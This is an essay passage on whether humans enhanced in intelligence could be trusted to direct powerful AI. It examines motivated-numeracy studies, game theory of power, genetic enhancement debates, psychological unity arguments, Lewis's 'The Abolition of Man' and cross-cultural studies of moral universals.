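The claim is a tentative forecast about people who don't exist yet. The history of science gives it mixed support. Isaac Newton spent many years on alchemy while doing some of the best physics ever done, and despite his intelligence, he did not see that only one of these projects was working. A defender of the claim could answer that Newton was not smart enough, or that he lived before anyone had studied how people deceive themselves.

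Calibration would also be much more useful for some jobs than for others. A technical panel that knew when it didn't understand its own design could refuse to hand it over. A panel of moral judges would find it hard to become calibrated, because nobody can count how many of its verdicts were right. A ruler who correctly estimates a 90 per cent chance of getting away with a theft has no less reason to steal.

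Yudkowsky has also suggested a more direct remedy, which he considers a long shot. People might train in a brain scanner that lit a lamp whenever they reasoned backwards from what they wanted to be true. If it worked, people of ordinary intelligence could use it too, and researchers could test it on volunteers before anyone enhanced a panel.

### Numbers and politics

Some psychologists have argued that able people are better at defending what they already believe. The best-known experiments use tables like this one, a fictional example from *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*:

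| Cities | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| With gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 |

In these invented data, crime increased in about 75 per cent of the cities with gun control and about 84 per cent of those without it, so the cities with gun control did better. Many people notice that 223 is larger than 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime, but the comparison requires proportions because the first row has more cities.

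Kahan and colleagues used a problem of this kind in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They told some participants that the numbers came from a trial of a skin-rash treatment, and others that they came from a study of a gun-control law. Participants who scored high on numeracy, the ability and inclination to use quantitative information, did much better than the rest on the skin-rash version. On the gun-control version, answers split along political lines, and the split was wider among the most numerate participants.

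One explanation is that people check an answer more carefully when they dislike it. In an invented example, the wrong answer occurs to everybody first. A numerate participant goes on to compare the proportions, and so gets the right answer, 80 per cent of the time if the first answer offends her politics and 50 per cent of the time if it suits them. A less numerate participant rarely manages the comparison, so she is right 20 per cent of the time in the first case and 15 per cent in the second. The numerate participant is right more often in both cases, but her accuracy depends much more on her politics, with a gap of 30 points instead of 5. A panel could therefore become more accurate while becoming less even-handed.

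Later studies cast doubt on the wider split. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test on five contentious issues with a large, nationally representative sample of Americans. Participants were more accurate when the correct answer suited their politics, even after the researchers controlled for their prior beliefs. But more numerate participants were more accurate whether or not the answer suited their politics, and the researchers did not find that numeracy increased the bias. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists four other studies, published between 2020 and 2022, that did not find the original effect, and describes the science as unsettled.

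Research on climate change gives a similar but less certain result. In the first study of *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, participants judged two fictitious studies, and more numerate participants were better at telling the two outcomes apart. Numeracy did not significantly change how far people leaned towards the conclusion they favoured, though the data were too weak to rule out an effect. The "Dark Factor", roughly a willingness to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense, did not change this leaning either.

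So ability with numbers probably doesn't make partisan bias worse, but it doesn't seem to remove it. More encouragingly, numerate people more often rejected a tempting wrong answer. This is some evidence that intelligence would protect a panel from bad arguments, at least those with a mistake that calculation can reveal. But a manipulator who knew the panel was good at arithmetic would choose an argument without that kind of mistake.

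### Agreement among very intelligent people

Intelligence ought to reduce disagreements that come from mistakes about facts. If two people both want fewer murders but disagree about gun control, understanding the evidence better could lead them to agree. It would do less to resolve the disagreement between the classical and negative utilitarians, who may agree on every fact about a galaxy and still want different things done with it.

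*HIA and X-risk part 2* is a companion to the essay that defended intelligence amplification. It lists reasons why amplification might backfire, but warns that its author does not believe many of them. One reason is that values may improve more slowly than technology, because people often need time more than new ideas. They have to absorb arguments, settle conflicts between the values they state and the ones they act on, and decide what they care about. A faster thinker might do some of this sooner, but would still have to make the decisions.

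The same essay raises the opposite worry, that enhanced people might agree with one another too much. If the first large group of them formed a close community, its members might make the same mistakes and stop catching each other's. Twelve brilliant people who all learned a view from the same teacher would provide little more evidence for it than one person would, but outsiders might reasonably take their agreement as strong evidence.

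One commenter on the essay doubts that intelligence brings much strategic judgment. He supposes that his IQ is 145 and estimates that about 11 million people score higher, though a reply called this a large overestimate. Almost none of them are working to reduce the risk from AI, although the arguments are now widely known. He concludes that more intelligence might do little to improve humanity's poor strategy while creating harder strategic problems. He assumes that people with good judgment would work on AI risk, but some of those people may have considered the risk and disagreed, and others may reasonably have thought they had nothing to contribute. Still, the observation is awkward for supporters of enhancement, because they mostly share his view of the risk.

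### Why intelligence may not restrain power

Intelligence can make selfish people behave well when good behaviour benefits them. Suppose two people meet repeatedly. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points per meeting, and if both cheat, each gets 1. Someone who cheats a cooperative partner gets 5 points once, but the partner never cooperates again. If there is always a 90 per cent chance of another meeting, steady cooperation earns 30 points on average, while cheating from the start earns only 14. A selfish person who thinks ahead will therefore cooperate, although a short-sighted one may take the 5 points. In this game, cooperation earns more than cheating whenever the chance of another meeting is above one half.

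If the partner cannot retaliate or walk away, cheating brings 5 points at every meeting, or 50 on average, while cooperation still brings 30. The foresight that led the intelligent person to cooperate now leads her to cheat, unless she cares about her partner. So even if intelligent people cooperate more in everyday life, that would be weak evidence about how they would behave with lasting power, because such power leaves others unable to retaliate or walk away.

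Direct evidence about honesty is scarce. Among the Indian students mentioned earlier, those who did better on tests of memory and arithmetic cheated about as much as the others. If intelligence is unrelated to honesty, enhancement would leave the panel's members about as honest as before but better at whatever they chose to do. *HIA and X-risk part 2* illustrates this worry with a three-year-old child. Suddenly giving the child an adult's strength would be disastrous, but the immediate danger would be small if the child also gained an adult's self-control.

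The essay also suggests that being the smartest people around could make enhanced people overconfident, both in their general judgment and about when it is acceptable to break a rule. People who adopt a controversial technology early may already be unusually reckless or dismissive of rules. Nobody has the data to test these guesses about psychology. A less speculative concern is that the further someone's abilities exceed those of the people who check on her, the harder it is for them to notice that she is mistaken or lying. Courts, audits and elections developed to control people within the present range of ability. This is also an answer to the reversal test, because it gives a reason why the present level of intelligence might suit our institutions better than a much higher one.

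Another worry is that enhanced people might think less of everyone else. In the comments on *How to make superbabies* (2025), a post on using genetics to produce healthier and much more intelligent children, one user pointed out that humans often deny moral importance to animals because animals lack certain mental abilities, and suggested that enhanced people might treat ordinary people the same way. Another replied that people with IQs above 160 have not dismissed those below 100, but conceded that a far larger gap might be different. The reply fairly describes most very intelligent people today, but in the twentieth century eminent scientists supported laws, passed in more than thirty American states, to sterilise people whom officials judged mentally unfit.

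A more hopeful user in the same discussion argued that the most evil people in history were not the most intelligent, and that intelligent people can more easily see what is irrational in bad ethics. He added that a much higher IQ might have made Hitler less evil, since Hitler's actions led to his own death and the destruction of Germany. But the example shows only that Hitler was bad at getting what he wanted. A more intelligent Hitler might have foreseen defeat and given up the war, or planned it better.

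### Why today's range is a poor guide

All of this evidence comes from people within the ordinary range of ability, and a relationship that is weak within that range could matter much more beyond it. Suppose that intelligence and arrogance correlate at 0.1. A study of 200 people would usually miss such a weak link, and a committee choosing among ordinary candidates could safely ignore it. But if the panel's members were seven standard deviations above average in intelligence, and the trend stayed linear, they would on average be 0.7 standard deviations more arrogant than other people. About 10 per cent of them would be as arrogant as today's most arrogant 2 per cent. An equally weak link between intelligence and kindness would make them kinder by the same amount.

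The trend may not continue in a straight line. Supporters of genetic enhancement point out that most known genetic influences on intelligence add up, so they hope to combine many small improvements in one person. A commenter on *How to make superbabies* objects that the effects may add up only because people today carry a mixture of gene variants. Each variant might move some property of the brain closer to its best value, and too many moving it in the same direction would overshoot.

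For example, suppose that a setting works best at 10, the average person's is 7, and the points of ability a person loses equal the square of her distance from 10. A gene that raises the setting by 0.5 reduces the average person's loss from 9 points to 6.25, a gain of 2.75. Twenty such genes would raise the setting to 17 and the loss to 49, leaving her 40 points worse off, even though adding up their separate gains would predict an improvement of 55 points. Real genes affect many settings by unknown amounts, so this example only illustrates how good data about ordinary people could mislead. If some of those settings also influence caution or sympathy, overshooting in an attempt to raise intelligence could unintentionally change a person's character.

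Yudkowsky and Soares avoid much of this difficulty because they propose a modest enhancement, which they expect would leave people's brain architecture and emotions essentially unchanged. Today's evidence is therefore more relevant to their version of the proposal than to one involving people seven standard deviations above average.

### Making people kinder as well as smarter

An obvious reply to premise 4 is to improve character too. *HIA and X-risk part 2* acknowledges that kindness, conscientiousness and emotional control matter, but leaves them out of its definition of intelligence. The definition includes wisdom and good judgment in principle, but the essay says it means IQ in practice, because a trait that researchers can't easily measure is hard to increase. A commenter worried about producing people with exceptional technical ability but ordinary wisdom, and noted that nobody has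 a wisdom test comparable to an IQ test.

Someone in the discussion of *How to make superbabies* asked whether editing for traits such as empathy could be a simple first step towards alignment. The reply was that very little is known about how to do this. Much of the genetic variation in personality seems to come from combinations of genes, so researchers cannot just add up the effects of single variants. They would need more complicated models and probably at least a few million genetic samples. The project's supporters hoped to look into this at some point. A critic responded that this was starting to sound a lot like AI, where capabilities are the easy problem, alignment is the hard one, and people are charging ahead with capabilities.

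A defender of the project called the two cases utterly different. The defender argued that a very intelligent child could not rapidly redesign herself into something far more powerful, because human skulls are fixed in size and people need years of care and learn much of what they know from others. She would also feel fear, love, empathy and guilt, whether or not anyone had edited her genes. The defender did not claim that these differences guarantee safety.

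This answers part of the criticism. AI designers have to produce good motives, whereas parents start with a child who will probably have roughly the usual ones. But the people who did the worst things in history also felt fear and love, and presumably most of them felt guilt about something. The critic's comparison is about the order of work, and he seems to be right about that, because supporters know far more about how to raise intelligence than about how to improve character.

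The participants' guesses about how many people are already good enough varied widely. The defender thought about 99 per cent of people are kind or at least not actively harmful, even when they have the choice. Another user expected at least 20 per cent of Americans to support efforts to harm him or people he cares about. A third thought at most 5 per cent of people could control an obedient superintelligence without risking suffering on an enormous scale, and a fourth would trust 25 to 30 per cent with one. None of them offered data. The guesses also concern different roles, since a good neighbour or colleague can still be a terrible choice to command a superintelligence.

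If selection for character became possible, supporters would have to decide what to select for. One supporter suggested a desire to do good for others, the ability to tell helpful behaviour from harmful, long-term planning, and a willingness to take abstract ideas seriously. He also wanted people who punish antisocial behaviour, because a society too gentle to do so would be easy to exploit. These traits can conflict. A person who takes abstract ideas very seriously may follow a bad one further than her neighbours would, and someone who enjoys punishing wrongdoers may be dangerous when she misidentifies them.

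Yudkowsky has a mixed view of the suggestion to breed people to be both friendly and intelligent. He thinks it has an advantage over building an AI, because many people already have the desired qualities and the process starts from minds very similar to our own. But selecting for one trait usually brings others with it. He also expects strange results if breeders tried to produce people nicer than anyone has ever been, because such people would be outside the range that human psychology evolved to handle.

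### Who would choose the character

Parents are the most likely to choose first. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Eugenics Lurk in the Shadow of CRISPR* links to a September 2026 article in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which Ghirardi, Van Hootegem and Harden write that embryo screening for behavioural traits is no longer speculative. Prospective parents in the United States can already buy genetic tests marketed as helping them choose among IVF embryos. The availability of these tests does not show that they predict character well.

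*The principle of genomic liberty* proposes that parents should have the right to choose their children's genomes without state regulation, with some exceptions. One supporter illustrated where he would draw the line, using scales on which 100 is average. He thinks parents should not create a child at 170 for disagreeableness and 140 for lack of conscientiousness, since that is most of the way to a violent psychopath. But he thinks they should be free to choose 130 and 115 on the same scales, which he associates with creative genius. Whether 130 for disagreeableness is acceptable depends on how much unpleasantness a society should tolerate for the sake of creativity, and people with different values will disagree about that.

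Critics feared that parents would choose ruthlessness because it helps children get ahead, or that the people most eager to enhance their children would be those most interested in power. The supporter doubted that many parents would do this, and expected mistakes to get corrected because children could object to their parents' choices once they grew up. This works for a child who resents a disability, but less well if the parents have chosen traits that make the child approve of their choice. Parents who select for deference to authority, for instance, may raise adults who see nothing wrong with it.

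A commenter on *Genomic emancipation* strongly opposed letting parents select personality traits, and later explained that he meant values. He didn't mind parents influencing willpower, but thought a person's values are what make her who she is. The distinction is useful, but it may not hold for genes. A gene that makes someone more sensitive to other people's pain affects both her abilities and what she will care about.

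A government could appoint a committee to decide instead of parents, but the committee would also need good values. This is manageable if the committee only wants to exclude extreme cruelty, because almost everyone agrees that a sadist should not sit on the panel. It is much harder if the committee wants to choose how sympathetic the panel's members should be, and to whom. If it selected embryos for unusually strong sympathy with animals, it would largely determine the panel's view of how much a chicken's suffering counts, about twenty-five years before the panel met.

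## The argument that all humans share one nature

Psychological unity, the best-known reply to premise 1, starts from what people have in common, whereas selecting embryos for sympathy assumes that people differ in how sympathetic they are. Its defenders expect an enhanced human to keep the mental machinery everyone shares, and so to disagree with other people much less than an AI might.

### Why complex machinery is nearly universal

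A complex adaptation is a feature that evolved to do a job and needs many parts to do it, such as the eye or the immune system. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, ask how all humans can have the same complex adaptations when each person has a unique set of genes. Their answer depends on sexual reproduction, in which a child gets a random half of each parent's genes, so a combination that worked well in a parent usually breaks up in the child.

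The more genes an adaptation needs, the closer to universal each one has to be. Suppose an adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each gene, independently of the others. The chance that a given person has all ten is 1 in 1,024. Natural selection can do little to spread these genes, because each of them mostly ends up in people who can't use it. If 99 per cent of people carry each gene, about 90 per cent have the full set. But complex adaptations need hundreds or thousands of genes, according to Tooby and Cosmides, and with just a hundred genes, each carried by 99 per cent of people, only about 37 per cent would have them all.

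Yudkowsky's *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) describes how a set of interdependent genes evolves. If gene B is useful only to people who have gene A, B has little advantage until A is common. A therefore has to spread first, because it is useful by itself, and genes that depend on both can spread only later. By the time dozens of genes support an adaptation, nearly everybody has it. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody has highly developed mental machinery that most other people lack, and that Einstein's brain must have had very nearly the same design as anyone else's.

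One commenter objected that B could start to spread when only a fifth of people had A, provided B did no harm to the rest. This is true if B depends only on A, because B would keep a fifth of its advantage. But if B depended on five other genes, each carried independently by a fifth of the population, it would keep only 1/3,125 of its advantage. The objection therefore holds only for simple adaptations.

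The calculation also assumes that people inherit each of the genes independently, but neighboring genes on a chromosome are often inherited together. Tooby and Cosmides think this can keep a few interacting genes together, but not 20 or 100. Biologists have since found exceptions in other animals. In the ruff, a wading bird, a reversed stretch of chromosome holds together roughly a hundred genes, and males that carry it look and behave differently from other males. Nobody has found a similar block of genes that divides humans into personality types.

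The argument holds for men and women despite their physical differences. Both sexes carry nearly all the genes for both male and female anatomy, and a single gene on the Y chromosome determines which develops. In alligators, the temperature of the egg determines this instead. If only women carried the genes for a womb and only men carried the genes for testes, their children would get a random mixture of both.

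Selection should use up variation, so anyone making this argument also has to explain why people's genes still differ so much. Tooby and Cosmides think the main reason is disease. Parasites adapt to the proteins that are most common among their hosts, so anyone with unusual proteins has an advantage. They compare people to three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. Termites that eat through the wooden house can't move on to the brick one, but all three houses are equally good to live in.

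Heritability is often misunderstood. It measures how much of the difference between people in a trait comes from differences in their genes. The number of legs people are born with has a heritability of about zero because nearly everyone is born with two, even though people have two legs because of their genes. Likewise, a finding that kindness is heritable shows that genes contribute to differences in how kind people are, not that some people lack the psychological mechanisms for kindness.

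Yudkowsky cites Donald Brown's list of human universals as evidence that the argument holds for minds as well as bodies. People in every known culture tell stories, make promises and become sexually jealous. They also seem to feel the same basic emotions and show them with the same facial expressions.

### What the argument still has to show

A shared brain design is some way from trustworthiness. To get there, a defender of the proposal needs three more claims:

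- people with the same mental machinery have the same basic motives;
- people with the same basic motives have similar values;
- those values survive enhancement.

*The Psychological Unity of Humankind* doesn't make these claims. When a reader guessed that the post was meant to lead up to a morality common to all humans, Yudkowsky answered that it had a different purpose.

### Whether the same machinery gives the same motives

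Tooby and Cosmides themselves say that a mechanism can be universal while its settings vary from person to person. They suppose that everyone has the same complex mechanism for aggression, but some people inherit a "shorter fuse", so less provocation makes them aggressive. A person's surroundings can also change the settings. A child whose family treats her violently may become readier to use violence as an adult, because her early experience was evidence that she would live in a violent world.

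A commenter on Yudkowsky's post applies this to pity. Everyone may have a pity mechanism, but its strength varies greatly, and in psychopaths it seems to be broken. So if we know only that someone is human, we can conclude only that they will feel some unknown amount of pity, or none. The amount can matter a great deal, but this conclusion goes too far, because most people do feel a fair amount of pity, and we have no similar reason to expect any from an AI.

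Suppose that two people each help a stranger whenever

*w* × *b* > *c*,

where *b* is the benefit to the stranger, *c* is the cost to the helper, and *w* is the weight the helper gives to strangers. One person's *w* is 0.5 and the other's is 0.05. If help worth 100 points to the stranger costs the helper 1 point, both will help. If it costs 10, only the first will. Neighbours who had seen them only in cheap cases would think them equally kind. A panel with a galaxy to spend might find most kinds of help cheap, and then the difference would matter less. It would matter again if the best way to help other people was for the panel to give up power.

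Kaj Sotala's *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010) goes further and questions how uniform the settings can be after thousands of years of recent evolution. The post summarises *The 10,000 Year Explosion*, in which Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending accept that humans have probably not had time to develop new complex adaptations since leaving Africa, but argue that minor adaptations can spread quickly and have large effects. By their account, nobody in central or northern Europe had the gene for digesting milk as an adult 7,000 to 8,000 years ago, and about 80 per cent of people there have it now. Behaviour can also change quickly, at least when someone selects for it. A Russian scientist took only forty years to breed friendly foxes that enjoyed human company.

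The foxes' breeder made them friendlier just by choosing among differences that already existed. If human dispositions are as easy to shift, breeding or embryo selection could make people much kinder, which would help the proposal, but it could also make them much more ruthless.

Tooby and Cosmides argue that ethnic groups are not different types of human, because 85 per cent of human genetic variation lies within groups and only 7 per cent between what people call races. Cochran and Harpending reply, as Sotala reports, that about 70 per cent of dogs' genetic variation lies within breeds, yet Great Danes and Chihuahuas differ enormously because many small genetic differences push in the same direction. The percentages alone therefore cannot prove that groups have the same average dispositions. But the reply gives no evidence that human groups differ as breeds do, and dog breeding involved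 far more deliberate selection than anything in human history.

The book's suggestions about human minds are much more speculative than its facts about milk. For example, Cochran and Harpending suggest that farming societies may have selected for submissiveness because their rulers got rid of rebels. The objection to psychological unity doesn't depend on such claims, because the differences between individuals in the same village are enough to support it. Even if Cochran and Harpending are right about everything, they have described different settings of shared machinery. Tooby and Cosmides had already allowed for some local differences in traits such as the threshold for anger.

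Some strategies may also persist because they are rare. Game theorists illustrate this with "hawks", who fight over anything valuable, and "doves", who back down if the other side fights. Suppose a prize is worth 4 points, the loser of a fight suffers an injury worth 10, and two doves share the prize. A single hawk among doves gets 4 points at every meeting, while the doves get 2 from one another, so hawks spread. As hawks become more common, they injure each other more often. The population settles at 40 per cent hawks, where both strategies average 1.2 points, so natural selection would maintain an aggressive minority indefinitely.

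Tooby and Cosmides accept that such strategies may exist in humans, but deny that bullies could have one complex set of genes and everyone else another, because sexual reproduction would break up the two sets. Everyone would have to carry the genes for both strategies, and a simple genetic switch or a cue from the surroundings would select one. They set three tests for such a trait: its parts must vary together, those parts must work together to serve a purpose, and the strategy must become less successful as it becomes more common. They knew of no personality trait that had passed all three. A commenter on *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* nevertheless suspected that many rare types exist.

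Their answer defends the claim about shared machinery, but it gives little reason to trust people. Men and women have nearly the same genes and very different bodies, so a switch could also give people with nearly the same genes very different characters. If a cue controls the switch, trust is even harder to justify, because a panel member who had behaved like a dove all her life might become a hawk when her circumstances changed.

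### Whether the same motives give the same values

Two people can have identical motives and still want incompatible things. If two men are equally jealous and love the same woman, their similarity makes them enemies. One reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that this is a problem for plans to have an AI act on the desires humans share. If people mostly want to promote their own ends, they may share few desires, however alike their minds are.

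Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008) offers a way to get from a shared nature to shared values, at least for moral questions. In his example, Bob and Sally disagree about an issue, and neither can inspect the standards that ultimately produce their moral judgments. They agree to presume, until someone proves otherwise, that they share a moral frame of reference, and therefore that at least one of them is mistaken. Yudkowsky extends this presumption even to a psychopath who would, if fully informed, choose to take a pill that made him care about others. Yudkowsky thinks we should conclude that there is nothing to argue about only when dealing with things like paperclip maximisers.

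This is sensible advice on how to argue, because people who assume that their opponents can't be reasoned with will miss many chances to reach agreement. But the panel would need evidence, not just a presumption. Bob is satisfied if his morality and Sally's match "up to the third decimal place", or closely enough to give the same answer on the issue they are discussing. That could be enough for an argument between two citizens but not for someone who will optimise the whole future. Carlsmith points out that classical and negative utilitarians share their biology, their styles of thinking and even their blogging communities, yet want opposite extremes.

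Another reader pointed out that a shared nature can't settle such disputes. Humans may be nearly identical compared with all possible minds and still differ enormously by human standards. It would also make little sense to tell a woman that her moral view is contrary to human nature, since she is human and holds it.

The evolutionary argument also gives a reason to expect disagreement about the panel's questions. Tooby and Cosmides say that the more a trait affected survival and reproduction, the more uniform selection makes it. People therefore vary more in their taste in hats or their beliefs about gods than in their wish to keep breathing. Views on the rights of software minds or the best size for a galactic population made no difference to survival in the Stone Age, so there was no selection pressure to make them uniform. These views may still draw on older dispositions such as pity,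 which could limit how much they vary.

Culture can produce further differences, because the calculation with ten genes doesn't apply to it. When a reader asked whether ideas must be universal too, Yudkowsky replied that people can make large jumps by changing many parts of an idea or invention at once. A child can learn all ten commandments from one book, including some that make sense only alongside the others, rather than getting a random half from each parent as she does with genes. A complex moral code, unlike a complex organ, can therefore last for centuries among a minority of humans.

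Defenders can answer that every moral code has to suit the minds that learn it, so shared human psychology limits how strange a code can become. That is surely true, but the limits have allowed both pacifism and human sacrifice. Culture may also lead people with the same disposition to very different conclusions. In the discussion of *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, one commenter suggested that people on the autism spectrum are unusually drawn to consistent moral systems. Another thought such people would have worked on theology in the Middle Ages and might be utilitarians or libertarians today. Neither gave any data, but people who value consistency could plainly end up with any of these views.

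### Whether the shared machinery survives enhancement

The argument for psychological unity explains why evolution couldn't create a separate kind of human, but it doesn't rule out engineers creating one. Sex breaks up new combinations of genes before selection can favour them, but someone who edits an embryo can make a hundred matching changes at once. Someone who edits a brain emulation doesn't have to work with genes. Yudkowsky's reply about inventions also applies, because an enhanced human would partly be an invention.

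How much of this matters depends on the method. Embryo selection picks from genetic variants that people already carry. Yudkowsky compares such variants to slightly smoother feathers on a bird's wing, and suggests that Einstein happened to have a dozen that worked well together. A child with even more of them would still have ordinary human biology.

The machinery could still work differently if enough settings moved far enough. Tooby and Cosmides compare an organism to a car engine, which can tolerate a small change in one part but will stop after a radical change unless the other parts change to match. Combining hundreds of gene variants therefore carries the risk of overshooting mentioned earlier. This makes shared human nature a much better reason to trust people a step or two beyond Einstein than to trust people far outside the human range, and the argument barely applies to a heavily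 edited emulation.

### Shared faults

If the defenders are right that people share one nature, people also share whatever is dangerous in it. Tooby and Cosmides describe a rule that every human mind may contain, which is to be aggressive when aggression is likely to work. They use it to explain how physically strong people could be more aggressive than weak people although everyone has the same mechanism. Other kinds of power should have the same effect. A frail scholar who is given command of an army becomes more likely to win a fight than any wrestler. If she has this rule, her earlier years of gentleness may show only that aggression would not have worked for her then.

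A mechanism can also remain inactive for a lifetime. Tooby and Cosmides think that every normal adult has the machinery for sexual jealousy, but that someone whose partners have never given her reason to be jealous may never have felt that way. She might sincerely say that she isn't a jealous person. Yudkowsky proposed an evolved tendency to exploit power, which would be hidden in the same way.

If the tendency is a complex adaptation, the argument for psychological unity implies that nearly everyone has it, and no committee will find twelve people without it. If many people lack it, a committee could look for them, but then humans differ in one of the respects that matter most. Defenders of the proposal can take a middle position, that everyone has the tendency but it takes much greater temptation to trigger it in some people. The committee would then be back to testing how candidates respond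 to a temptation that it can't reproduce.

A shared nature does not prove premise 2, however. Pity, guilt and anger at bullies are presumably as universal as ambition, so they would also be present in everyone who gained power. The argument does not establish which of these motives would prevail. It does suggest that great power would tend to affect ordinary people in similar ways.

A shared nature also makes it harder for panel members to correct one another. If a manipulator finds an argument that exploits a blind spot common to all humans, it may fool all twelve members, and adding more would not help. Members are better at catching mistakes that come from one person's upbringing or temperament. Some of the differences that make premise 1 worrying are therefore useful against the manipulation described in premise 3.

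### Lewis on those who remake human nature

The writer C. S. Lewis gave a reason to think a shared nature would stop protecting people once someone could redesign it. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he imagines a generation that can use selective breeding, education and psychology to give its descendants whatever values it likes. He calls the few people who choose these values the conditioners. Earlier teachers, in his view, lived under the same moral law as their pupils and passed on what they had received, as grown birds teach young birds to fly. He compares the conditioners to poultry-keepers, who shape their birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

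Lewis thinks the conditioners will have no moral basis for their choice. They can't appeal to duty, because they are deciding whether later generations will have a sense of duty at all. The same applies to kindness and to concern for future generations. On his view, the conditioners are left with only their own impulses, which depend on accidents like heredity and digestion. Lewis doesn't assume that the conditioners began as bad people or that power has corrupted them, so his argument doesn't depend on premise 2.

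Carlsmith discusses the argument in another essay and rejects much of it. Lewis believed in an objective moral law, and thought that without one, anybody who shapes other people's values is a tyrant. Carlsmith replies that if no such law exists, this would make ordinary parents tyrants, since a small child has no settled values for them to respect. He also distinguishes changing a person from choosing who will exist. Rewiring a paperclip lover's brain while she sleeps wrongs her, but creating a person who loves joy overrides nobody's wishes, and the new person may be glad to be alive. Carlsmith thinks she is also free, because she acts on her own reasons even though someone else chose what kind of person she would be.

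He thinks that people can coherently judge their own values while relying on them. A conditioner asked whether to stop loving joy and start loving cruelty can say no, because she doesn't want a cruel world. This seems right for values she holds firmly, but it helps less when her values are unsettled. If she has to decide how strongly later generations should sympathise with insects, her present values may permit a wide range of answers, and her mood that morning could determine which she picks, much as Lewis feared.

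Carlsmith still shares part of the worry. A dictator could fill the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime, and none of them would object. Carlsmith therefore wants humanity to become far wiser before anybody makes an irrevocable choice about future values.

Lewis's argument has little force against modest enhancement by itself. A woman who improves her memory with a drug still feels pity and guilt that she did not design, and she isn't choosing anyone else's conscience. A panel that works only on a technical problem isn't choosing anyone's conscience either. If a committee chose embryos for their character, its members would be closer to Lewis's conditioners than the resulting panel would be. A panel that judges what is valuable also comes close, even if its members are unenhanced, because the government plans to build its verdicts into an AI that may influence what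 later people care about.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose each generation of enhanced people designs the next, and each cares 5 per cent less about strangers than the one before. No generation would see much wrong with its children, but after twenty generations people would care roughly 36 per cent as much about strangers as the original generation did. The programme could compare each new generation with the people who started the programme instead of with its parents. For that to work, the enhanced people in charge would have to keep accepting the original standard after they had stopped sharing it.

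## How alike human values are when measured

If all humans share most of their mental machinery, some of the similarity should show in what they praise, what they rank highest and what they do with money. Researchers have measured all three. A man may tell an anthropologist that stealing is wrong, rank family above honesty in a questionnaire, and keep a wallet he finds in the street. Each of these is evidence about his values, but how alike people seem depends on which one a study records.

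### Rules that people state

The anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals (1991), which Yudkowsky cites in support of psychological unity, includes moral ideas such as reciprocity, generosity, empathy, hospitality and property. An idea only has to be present in every society to be on the list, so hospitality would qualify even if everyone admired it in one society and only a few people did in another. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, also note that Brown's book provides no data, so they treat his claims as hypotheses.

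The researchers tested their own theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, which predicts that people everywhere will consider seven kinds of behaviour good. They used anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies, selected to represent all regions of the world. Two of the researchers read 3,460 paragraphs and noted where a text presented one of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 relevant paragraphs independently, and the three settled their differences by discussion. "Value" here means a rule that people in a society state, or that an anthropologist reports they hold.

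| Behaviour | An example that counted | Societies with a record of people approving of it |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | Not stealing, at least from one's own group | 90% |
| Helping family | Caring for a frail relative | 78% |
| Helping one's group | Going to war to defend it | 73% |
| Reciprocating | Returning a favour, or taking revenge | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | Obeying people higher in a hierarchy | 58% |
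| Bravery | Withstanding pain | 53% |
| Dividing disputed resources | Meeting in the middle over a border | 15% |

Of the 962 moral judgments in the study, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific, who, according to one account, admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk describe them as approving of respect for property.

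This is strong evidence against the view that moral rules vary without limit. The low figure for dividing resources does not show that most societies reject fairness, because the anthropologists had not set out to record these seven rules, and the researchers found more of the rules in societies that had more text written about them. But the method made favourable judgments easy to find, since it counted a mention of "property rights" as approval. The theory is also hard to refute. If people condemn a gang for its loyalty during a robbery, Curry and colleagues can reply that the loyalty damaged some larger form of cooperation.

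In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked what would count against the theory. He mentioned utilitarian friends who think family ties carry no special moral weight, and communities of anarchists who would reject deference to superiors. A study of what whole societies approve of will usually miss such people, but one of them could easily sit on a panel of twelve.

A bigger difficulty with using the result against premise 1 is that several of the rules require people to favour their own side. The coding instructions counted siding with one's family in a dispute, avenging a relative's death and giving preferential treatment to one's own group as examples. Two clans in a blood feud may therefore be killing each other because they follow exactly the same rules. The property rule also leaves open who can own what. Curry and colleagues noticed considerable variation,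 including in whether people could own each other, so a slave-owner and an abolitionist could both count as respecting property.

Their theory gives a reason to worry about great power, because it predicts that people who face different problems of cooperation will prioritize different values. A panel that needed nobody else would no longer face most of those problems, so the rules its members share today could be a poor guide to how they would behave.

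That worry would be smaller if people were born with the rules. Bloom argued that babies already find some physical attacks wrong. Neuroscience News' *Study Challenges the Idea of Innate Morality* describes a test of a related claim, that infants prefer characters who help others to characters who hinder them. More than 1,000 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months chose the two about equally often. The result removes one argument for inborn morality but does not refute the idea, because a preference could still develop later without anyone teaching it, as teeth do.

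### Extending the search to 256 societies

*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the study with a computer program that counts words associated with each of the seven behaviours, such as "kept her promise" for reciprocity. It estimated that most of the seven are present in most of 256 societies, with only small differences between regions. Curry helped to develop the theory and worked on both studies, so the second is not an independent replication.

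The program was also much less accurate than human readers. In the paragraphs that people had already coded, it found family values 579 times, compared with the readers' 138. Its agreement with the readers ranged from 0.08 for fairness to 0.25 for family, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The figures for the additional societies are therefore probably too high.

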